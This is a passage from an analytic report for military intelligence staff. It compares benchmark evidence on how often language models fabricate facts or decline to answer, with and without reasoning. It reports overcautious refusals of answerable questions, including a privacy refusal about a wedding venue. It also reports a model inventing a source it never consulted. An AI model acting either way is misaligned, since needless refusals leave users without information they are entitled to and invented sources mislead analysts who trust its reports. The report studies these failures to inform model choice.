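On SimpleQA without browsing, OpenAI found roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers for o3 as for the two Claude models. OpenAI interprets the Claude models' refusals as a sign that they were aware of their own uncertainty. But a model that refuses mostly the questions it would have got wrong should have a higher ratio than a similar model that answers nearly everything. Either the Claude models would have had a lower ratio than o3 without their refusals, or they refused many questions that they could have answered correctly.

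Results by subject support the same conclusion. Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of questions about music and answered only a quarter of the rest correctly. Opus 4 refused 62 percent and answered half of the rest correctly. Both refused about a third of history questions.

Some refusals were unrelated to uncertainty. Sonnet 4 cited privacy when it declined to name the building where an Indian video blogger had married. Opus 4 named the venue, and the grader accepted its answer. An analyst who asks about a foreign commander's family ties could get the same kind of refusal and wrongly conclude that the model has no information.

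In another example, OpenAI asked a leading question about how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet and small-press publisher. The allegations existed only in the question. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the false premise, and the Claude models declined to answer. The o3 model accepted the premise, replying that the allegations had no effect because Benveniste died in 1990 and describing them as recent. An intelligence section runs the same risk when it asks a model why an enemy unit withdrew before anyone has established that it did.

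Neither company presented the exercise as a ranking. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's and advised against sweeping claims. Anthropic noted that both companies had tested the models through developer interfaces, with some external safety filters relaxed, so users of the finished products might see different behaviour. Automatic grading also introduced some errors. When asked for the title of the second video uploaded to YouTube, Opus 4 replied that it was difficult to identify, and the grader marked this as correct.

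### AA-Omniscience and the record to late 2026

Developers choose which tests to publish, so outside measurements are useful. The largest set comes from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models. A program drafts the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, and people review the drafts. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

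Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate, with partly correct answers counted as abstentions. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the scoring rule with *k* = 1.

Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly gives the error rate:

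$$\text{error rate} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

The net score offers a shortcut, since the error rate is also the accuracy minus the net score.

When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that only three models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

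In version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In August it had also replaced the model that checks answers across its tests, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this changed most models' overall index scores by less than a point. Differences of a few points between editions therefore mean little, but a rise from 5 to more than 40 in ten months is far too large to come from such changes.

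Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Subtracting its net score from its accuracy gives an error rate of 22 percent. Out of every 100 questions, it fails to get 32 right and answers 22 of those incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate about 70 percent. About three quarters of the answers it gives are correct, so this rate does not mean that most of its answers are invented.

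Gemini 4 Carbon is more cautious. Its hallucination rate of 11 percent and net score of 54 imply that it gets about 59 percent of the questions right and between 4 and 5 percent wrong. If an intelligence section sent 1,000 questions of this difficulty to each model, Fable 5.1 would return about 680 right answers and 220 wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon would return about 585 right and 45 wrong, which is 95 fewer right answers and 175 fewer wrong ones. The share of attempted answers that are wrong would fall from 24 percent with Fable 5.1 to 7 percent with Gemini 4 Carbon.

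Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, so it gives a wrong answer to at most 4 questions in 100, however many it gets right. It falls outside the top three on net score, which implies an accuracy below about 49 percent. In Artificial Analysis' September figures, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 and an accuracy no higher than the third-placed model's 65 percent, so it got at most about 21 percent of the questions wrong.

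The strongest models of late 2026 therefore fabricate far less on this test than those of a year earlier, but their rates still differ by a factor of five or more. A low rate alone is not enough reason to choose a model. In September the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, was MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests it has about one billion parameters. A model that small most likely got that result by declining to answer almost every question.

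Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from March 2026 also show the pattern that OpenAI found in 2025, with error rates that work out at 45 percent for o1, 54 percent for o3 and 60 percent for o4-mini. Among the questions each model attempted, o1 and o3 were wrong almost equally often, at 57 and 58 percent, so o3 gave more wrong answers almost entirely because it gave more answers. The November version of GPT-4o, a direct model, had an error rate of 30 percent, but it attempted only half of the questions and was wrong on 61 percent of those. It gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models, but any answer it did give was more likely to be wrong than one from o1 or o3.

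### The same model with reasoning on and off

The March results also list many models both with reasoning on and with it off. Comparing these pairs is better than comparing generations, because most of what the model learned from its training data should be the same. The table gives figures for eight pairs, calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, with reasoning off before the arrow and on after it.

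| Model (developer) | Correct | Error rate | Error rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 29% → 38% | 64% → 32% | 69% → 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 24% → 33% | 71% → 54% | 75% → 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 41% → 46% | 45% → 32% | 52% → 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 46% → 54% | 49% → 42% | 52% → 44% |
| Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | 24% → 31% | 60% → 61% | 71% → 66% |
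| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 23% → 34% | 37% → 42% | 62% → 55% |
| Hermes 4 405B (Nous Research) | 26% → 30% | 59% → 66% | 69% → 69% |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | 21% → 27% | 52% → 69% | 72% → 72% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in all eight pairs, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that thinking helps a model recall facts. Its effect on wrong answers varied in both size and direction. GPT-5.1 gave half as many wrong answers with reasoning on, while GLM-4.6 gave a third more.

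The last column explains much of the disagreement. When the model reasoned first, its answers were not noticeably less likely to be right in any of these pairs, but the share of questions it answered changed. GLM-4.6 answered 73 percent of the questions without reasoning and 96 percent with it, and the share of its answers that were right stayed the same. GPT-5.1's answer rate fell from 93 percent to 70 percent with reasoning. A larger share of Kimi K2.5's answers were right when it reasoned, but it gave more wrong answers in total because it abstained much less.

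Reasoning does not consistently increase or reduce fabrication in factual recall. It leads some models to guess when they would otherwise have abstained and has the opposite effect on others, possibly because developers reward different behavior. The effect can also vary with how much a single model reasons. GPT-5.2 got 43 percent of the questions wrong without reasoning, 38 percent at medium effort and 45 percent at its highest setting.

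These pairs were selected from a long list that also includes models whose rates barely changed, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, with 21 and 22 percent. A developer may train a model's two modes differently, so switching modes can change more than the amount of thinking. The March page lists hallucination rates of exactly 0 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but neither has an entry in the underlying tables, so the zeros almost certainly stand for missing data.

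### What the tests predict about an analyst's work

Asking a model that cannot search about a person or an obscure fact closely resembles analytic work that relies on recall from memory. An analyst who asks a chatbot on a closed network about a foreign officer is doing what OpenAI did with its Wikidata templates. The tests therefore give a fair idea of the risk in such work, and they suggest that the choice of model and how readily it declines to answer matter more than whether it reasons.

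Even for this task, the published rates may be too favourable. Everyone in OpenAI's Wikidata test has an entry in a public database, but many brigade commanders do not. Kalai and colleagues expect models to invent facts that rarely appear in training text. OpenAI also found that models did best on its questions about stable, well-organised subjects and worst where the answer depended on a date. Much of what an intelligence section wants to know depends on a date, such as who commands a unit this month or where it was last week. AA-Omniscience covers more subjects but has no military field, and its designers warn that the best model in one field is often not the best in another.

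Seeing the test questions during training does not seem to have raised models' scores much. Artificial Analysis keeps part of the test private, and across 86 models, net scores on the private and public questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that SimpleQA became almost trivial once models could browse, so a model's high error rate without search is weak evidence of how often it will err when an analyst uses it with search. But SimpleQA's questions all have answers on the open web. Search is unlikely to help as much with facts that an adversary is trying to hide, because it may find nothing or find planted information. A system on a classified network can search only what its owners have loaded into it.

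The tests are least informative about work with a packet of reports, because a model's ability to recall a bridge's load limit doesn't show whether it would copy the limit correctly from the engineers' report. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a public leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise supplied texts. A checking program looks for claims that the text does not support, so a true detail from the model's memory counts as an error. In early 2025, Vectara reported that DeepSeek-R1 added unsupported material several times as often as DeepSeek-V3, its direct counterpart. Both models are now old, but the finding concerns grounding errors, which PersonQA doesn't measure.

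A summary of one text is still simpler than a staff brief. Artificial Analysis runs a version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that comes closer, with 120 private tasks in which a model reads case documents and drafts legal work from them. Artificial Analysis used to grade each draft only against a list of criteria. It now also checks every draft against the case documents, and a draft that contains a material fabrication scores zero even if it meets all the criteria. A military brief with a sound scheme of manoeuvre but an invented fuel figure would fail under that rule.

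## Controlled comparisons: reasoning training and thinking time

Switching reasoning on and off in one model shows how thinking affects that model's answers. It doesn't show the effect of the model's earlier reasoning training, or whether longer thinking works better. Researchers have studied both questions with designs that control for more variables than a comparison of two products does, though none controls for everything.

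### Three ways of training a reasoning model

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with versions that answer directly. They grouped the reasoning models by training. Four had learned from worked demonstrations and then from reinforcement learning, the usual combination. Three had only the reinforcement learning, and five had only the demonstrations, mostly distilled from a stronger model. Every model answered questions from memory on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, which is easier and larger, with nearly 18,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the direct version before the arrow and the reasoning model after it.

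| Training | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both | Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
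| Reinforcement only | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Demonstrations only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Demonstrations only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Demonstrations only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
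| Demonstrations only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Demonstrations only | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with the full training gained accuracy on both tests. Three of their four gains on SimpleQA were a point or less, but their gains on TriviaQA were larger and were measured on far more questions. All eight models with only one kind of training lost accuracy when averaged over the two tests. Four of them lost accuracy on both tests, and the other four lost on one and gained on the other.

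Yao and colleagues conclude that the full training makes fabrication less likely and that either half alone makes it more likely. The pattern is consistent, but the groups differ in more than the kind of training. The models with full training are mostly their developers' main products, while the others are smaller related models or research models, and their data and rewards differ too. The pairs also differ in kind. The two Qwen3-32B scores come from one trained model with reasoning switched on and off, so they don't measure the effect of training. Yao and colleagues could not use the models that DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B were trained from, so they compared these two with related models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

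A larger problem is that Yao and colleagues measured accuracy and called the result hallucination. A model that fails to answer correctly may have invented a fact, declined to answer or produced nothing usable. They found models that repeated one flawed line of thought in different words, and models whose final answer did not match their reasoning. These failures were more common in models with only one kind of training, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's 30-point fall on TriviaQA probably includes many of them. An analyst who asks for a brigade commander's name and gets circular reasoning loses time but does not get a false name that could end up in a brief.

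Their results on uncertainty bear more directly on fabrication. When models had only one kind of training, the probabilities they assigned to their answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were right. A separate program that tried to read uncertainty from the models' internal state also had less success with these models than with the fully trained ones. A model that has lost this signal of uncertainty has no good basis for choosing which questions to decline.

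### The opposite result for DeepSeek-R1

Li and Ng, whose theory attributes fabrication to reinforcement learning on final answers, also tested models on three benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all of them. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods, and a second model judges whether each reply is truthful. HalluQA does much the same in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval they used, the model has to pick the true answer to a question from two candidates. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct responses for the model pairs that Li and Ng report in full, beside scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

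| Direct model → reasoning model | AIME 2024 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 39.2 → 79.8 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7 → 55.5 | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.7 → 50.4 | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 9.3 → 79.2 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

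The top three rows suggest that truthfulness falls as models improve at mathematics, but o1, in the last row, gained as much in mathematics as the others and was also more truthful than GPT-4o on every test. Li and Ng based their claim that reasoning training sharply increases fabrication on a chart of six pairs that leaves out the two OpenAI models.

Some of the lowest scores are hard to interpret. Guessing at random between the two answers would score 50 percent on HaluEval. DeepSeek-R1 scored close to that, at 51.8, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6. Either it chose the false answer much more often than the true one, or many of its outputs contained no choice that the grading program could read. Even the direct Qwen model scored below 50, so some of the test's difficulty has little to do with reasoning.

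Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to a wrong step in R1's reasoning. This is consistent with reasoning leading the model from a right answer to a wrong one. But they did not read the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so their sample shows how R1 fails but not how often reasoning does harm.

The two papers can both be right about DeepSeek-R1 because they measured different things. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can recall a fact, while TruthfulQA and HalluQA test whether it avoids asserting a falsehood. A reply that asserts nothing earns no credit on the first pair of tests and contains no falsehood on the second. If R1 abstained less than V3, it could have given more right answers and more wrong ones. Neither paper reports abstentions, so we cannot tell whether it did. Abstention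 also cannot explain the result on HaluEval, where the model must choose one of two answers and R1 fell furthest. Hu and colleagues discuss both papers in their survey of research on how reasoning models work, and treat the effect of the full training as a matter of debate.

### Accuracy and errors rising together

In other models, accuracy and errors do rise together. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for five models with reasoning off and on. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The models could not use search. The table's abstention shares and error rates per attempt are calculated from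 the published figures. For GPT-5 mini, "off" means its minimal setting, which produces few or no reasoning tokens.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 3% → 37% | 85% → 65% |
| GPT-5 mini, FRAMES | 22% → 47% | 62% → 31% | 16% → 22% | 74% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 13% → 29% | 29% → 59% | 58% → 12% | 70% → 67% |
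| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 17% → 51% | 25% → 35% | 58% → 14% | 60% → 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 23% → 28% | 38% → 46% | 40% → 26% | 62% → 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, FRAMES | 50% → 55% | 42% → 38% | 8% → 7% | 45% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 19% → 67% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 8% → 17% | 64% → 37% | 27% → 46% | 89% → 69% |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 47% → 64% | 92% → 91% |
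| Qwen3-14B, FRAMES | 9% → 18% | 37% → 34% | 54% → 48% | 81% → 65% |

In five of the ten rows, accuracy and wrong answers moved in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 42 of every 100 SimpleQA questions without reasoning and 88 with it, giving 16 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. With reasoning, both Qwen models lost a little accuracy on SimpleQA but gave far fewer wrong answers. A reader who judged by accuracy alone, as in Yao and colleagues' tables, would wrongly conclude that reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricate less on SimpleQA and Qwen3-14B fabricate more.

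The last column shows that, with reasoning on, the answers models chose to give on FRAMES were more reliable in all five cases, usually by a wide margin. On SimpleQA, they were much more reliable only for GPT-5 mini and did not improve at all for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning seems to help most when a model has to connect facts, such as a tank's weight and a bridge's weight limit. When the model has to produce one isolated fact, such as a commander's year of birth, reasoning mainly changes whether it answers.

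The wording of the prompt can also change how often a model declines to answer. The usual prompt in this study told models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80 percent of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues gave them different prompts without that instruction. GPT-5 mini still declined 37 percent of SimpleQA questions at low effort, less than half its rate with the instruction. Because the prompts differed, the abstention rates in the table are not comparable across models.

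### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so a model that abstains always gives up a chance of being right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, instead uses more than 35,000 questions, in 20 sets, that a model should not answer definitely. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information. One asks how much medicine to give a dog and includes the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A staff officer would make the same omission by asking how much fuel a brigade will burn on a march and giving the consumption per kilometre but not the distance.

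Kirichenko and colleagues measured the share of these questions on which a model abstained, counting a caveat or a request for the missing detail as abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the direct models they were trained from: DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24 percent lower on average in the reasoning models. It was also lower on mathematics and science problems with necessary context removed, even though reasoning training concentrates on those subjects. The models often invented the missing context. Some expressed doubt in the reasoning trace and then gave a definite final answer.

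Both reasoning models in that comparison learned from demonstrations alone, the kind of training that did badly in Yao and colleagues' tests. The 24 percent fall is therefore better evidence about learning from demonstrations than about the full training. The benchmark also included o1, which beat GPT-4o on some questions with false premises but not on the benchmark as a whole.

Another part of the study isolates reinforcement learning more closely. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure every stage on one model. They followed a Llama 3.1 base model through training on demonstrations, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Abstention improved overall, but it fell in the reinforcement learning stage, as expected from the argument about rewards. However,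 the stages come in a fixed order, and Tülu 3's reinforcement learning is much smaller in scale than the training behind a model such as o3.

Tülu 3's training did not improve abstention on questions whose supplied context lacks a necessary detail. These questions are the closest in the benchmark to staff work with a packet of reports. If a model fills such a gap with a plausible figure instead of reporting it, the staff may not know to collect the missing information.

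*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds a possible explanation. It found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but do not explicitly abstain when it can't. It also cites Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) as finding weaker abstention in reasoning models. If models do have information about solvability, training or instructions might get them to act on it. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question, did raise abstention in AbstentionBench, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can supply an ability to reason about uncertainty.

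Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention. In Artificial Analysis' figures from March 2026, GPT-5.1 abstained more often with reasoning on than off. That test uses questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how newer models treat questions that have no known answer.

### More thinking in the same model

Kirichenko and colleagues also let their two reasoning models use more reasoning tokens. Accuracy rose on problems that reward reasoning, while abstention generally fell. Zhao and colleagues studied longer thinking in more detail between June and August 2025, using 12 reasoning models and the same two sets of questions. Because each model stays the same throughout, differences in training cannot explain the results.

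The researchers lengthened the models' thinking in three ways. They raised the reasoning-effort setting on some models and the limit on reasoning tokens on others. For the open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, which made it continue.

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate with more thinking, and it did so because at the lowest limit, 256 tokens, it often ran out of tokens before finishing and then abstained. Its accuracy on FRAMES rose by 18 points as the limit increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not rise further at 2,048. The other models gained little accuracy from extra thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini produced ten times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort but was about equally accurate.

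Fabrication rose with longer thinking in four models, fell in two and showed no steady trend in six. On SimpleQA, the increases were about 25 points for gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI), more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reductions were about 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 4 for Grok-3 mini.

Thinking can reduce a model's errors, but thinking longer can increase them again. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 82 percent at minimal effort to 41 percent at low effort, then rose above 55 percent at high effort. A user who compared only the minimal and high settings would conclude that reasoning reduces fabrication and miss that low effort did best.

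Most of these changes came from shifts in the models' willingness to answer. Zhao and colleagues took the questions that a model answered wrongly at only one of two thinking levels and checked whether it had abstained or answered correctly at the other. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA at higher effort, it abstained in 93 percent of cases and answered correctly in 7 percent. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent of the new errors at higher effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. On FRAMES, four models got worse, and in each of them more than 70 percent of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined.

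These percentages cover only the questions where an error appeared or disappeared. They leave out questions that went from an abstention to a right answer, which would be a benefit of longer thinking. Accuracy on SimpleQA hardly rose, so there cannot have been many more of these questions than questions where a right answer was lost.

One pair of traces shows how more reasoning can lead a model to answer instead of abstaining. Gpt-oss-20b was asked when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. At low effort, it considered several years, noted that it was uncertain and abstained. At high effort, it began with similar doubts, proposed 2005, and then wrote that the society's list of fellows for 2005 "includes John Mylopoulos indeed", although it had no access to any list. It answered 2005, which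 was wrong, and by then its trace described it as fairly sure.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to human confirmation bias. They found it by reading traces from one model, so they can't say how common it is. It matters to analysts because the invented support took the form of a source. If a model did the same when asked who commands a brigade, its trace could cite an order of battle it never saw, and a reader might assume the model had consulted it.

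Both tests ask for answers of a few words. A longer product gives a model more chances both to err and to use what it has worked out, so the effort comparison on planning briefs in *MA-Bench* is separate evidence.

### A test in which abstaining hardly matters

If willingness to answer explains so much, a useful test would make every model answer every question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) presents such a test. One part of it, TrapQA, takes two scientists with similar careers, describes a person who could be either, and then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model must choose between the two names. In a simplified example, the description fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. Eight model settings were each given 2,925 questions, and only two responses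 in total failed to name one of the candidates.

The researchers ran four models at low and high thinking settings. They also asked about the decisive fact separately, with one question per scientist, to see whether the model knew it. The table gives error rates, with low thinking before the arrow and high thinking after it. For DeepSeek V3.2, the low setting means no reasoning.

| Model | All questions | Questions where the model knew both facts | All questions, with both profiles supplied |
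|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 19.0% → 2.6% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 34.5% → 6.0% | 3.4% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 7.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% → 3.1% | 2.0% → 2.6% | 0% → 0% |

More thinking cut errors by about three quarters for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Those models could not have achieved this by abstaining, so their choices must have improved. Much of the improvement came on questions where they already had the necessary facts. In cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly, it still made about 424 errors at low thinking and about 66 at high thinking. In these errors, it had correctly identified the scientist the description excluded when asked separately, but did not use that fact when choosing.

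The changes for the other two models were small. On 2,925 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made 19 more errors at high thinking and GPT-5.2 made 44 fewer, and a second run might well reverse either difference. Hu, Tong and colleagues used a Gemini model to write the questions, so they advise caution in ranking Gemini against the others. The four models are newer than those in the other controlled studies, though their developers have since replaced them with newer versions.

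Supplying the facts worked better than extra thinking. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low thinking got only 5 of the 2,925 questions wrong, compared with 182 at high thinking without them. With the profiles and high thinking, no model made any errors. An analyst who wants to know which of two officers fits a description would do better to attach their biographies than to raise the reasoning effort. The test is easier than real work in one respect, because the profiles always contain the answer, whereas a packet of reports on two officers may not.

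Hu, Tong and colleagues also tried to detect the errors automatically, using a small direct model, Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a wrong answer more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Methods that looked for uncertainty in the model's output scored only 0.53 to 0.58, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. A checker that compared both candidates with their full profiles scored 0.99.

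TrapQA does not show what happens when a model may decline to answer, and its designers say that it does not measure open-ended invention or failures to abstain. Thinking still makes models right more often in a forced choice, a real benefit that studies of willingness to answer can hide.

### The comparison nobody has made

These studies disagree partly because each one measures a different piece of the question. Yu and colleagues set out what it would take to show that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. An experimenter would change one specified thing, such as a stage of training or the amount of thinking, and measure two outcomes. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better on both. The experiment demonstrates the trade-off if

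$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

where δ<sub>R</sub> and δ<sub>F</sub> are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, which the experimenter chooses in advance. The statistical uncertainty around the results must lie wholly beyond both margins.

Suppose a developer decides that a change of at least 5 points in mathematics or 2 points in factual reliability would matter. It trains two copies of one base model identically, except that only one gets reinforcement learning. That copy scores 20 points higher in mathematics and 4 points lower in factual reliability, each give or take 3. The gain is well above the 5-point threshold, but the loss could be anywhere from 1 to 7 points. Since a 1-point loss would be too small to matter, the result suggests a trade-off but doesn't demonstrate one. More test questions could narrow the range.

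A test of thinking time must keep the model and its other settings fixed. A test of reasoning training must start from one base model and keep all other training choices constant. In either test, the same grader must score both versions on the same questions. Experimenters must also measure the quality of reasoning separately, because neither a longer trace nor the label "reasoning model" establishes that it is better.

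None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues checked, 34 from their own collection and 24 from further searches, met this standard. None qualified even when they dropped the requirement for margins and measures of uncertainty. Yao and colleagues' comparison fails because data, rewards and training methods change together, and because it has no separate measure of reasoning. Li and Ng's training experiment changes mathematical and factual training at the same time. The study of thinking time records how many tokens a model used, not how well it reasoned. The Tülu 3 comparison keeps a single line of training, but it measures whether a model declines unanswerable questions, not whether its other answers are true.

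The 58 studies were not well-matched experiments designed to show the trade-off in this form. They could have missed it even if it is large, so the absence of a positive result does not count against it. Yu and colleagues call the trade-off unresolved and warn that failing the test does not show that there is no harm. For the same reason, no one can claim that reasoning training leaves factual accuracy unharmed in general.

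Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest to an example, but its results also show a problem with the standard. Switching on its reasoning raised its accuracy on FRAMES by 34 points and its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 30 points, both far more than chance would produce. FRAMES mixes recall with reasoning, so it's an imperfect measure of reasoning ability. Even if it were accepted as one, whether factual reliability fell would depend on which rate the experimenter chose for *F*. On SimpleQA, the error rate doubled, but accuracy more than doubled and the error rate per attempt fell slightly. A staff section that has to correct every mistake could therefore conclude that reliability fell, while an analyst holding a single answer could conclude that it rose slightly.

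A headquarters can decide whether to leave reasoning switched on without settling the general question. It can run the model with and without reasoning on a few hundred of its own questions, including some whose answers aren't in its files, and count the wrong answers and the abstentions separately.

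## Multi-step problems: the gains, and the fabrication that remains inside them

The best argument for leaving reasoning on comes from multi-step problems whose answers a program can check. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026.

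The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems instead of 50. It was part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unusable, a perfect model would still have scored 58 percent, so the corrections explain little of the rise from 5 percent.

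ARC-AGI-3 tests a different skill, which is working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, much like a simple computer game, by acting in it. People can solve all of the environments, but the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9 percent, measured with another of the Foundation's harnesses, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The same model thus gained 37 percentage points from the software around it, so a headquarters that builds its own system should not expect to match a developer's best figure.

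OpenAI's published scores are the model's best results from any effort setting, according to a disclaimer on the company's post quoted in Fortune (2026), "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The setting with the best mathematics score is not necessarily the one that fabricates least, as GPT-5 mini's results at high effort showed.

These gains also appear between generations of models, so reasoning can't account for all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models even when prevented from reasoning. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings.

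### Combining facts with reasoning on and off

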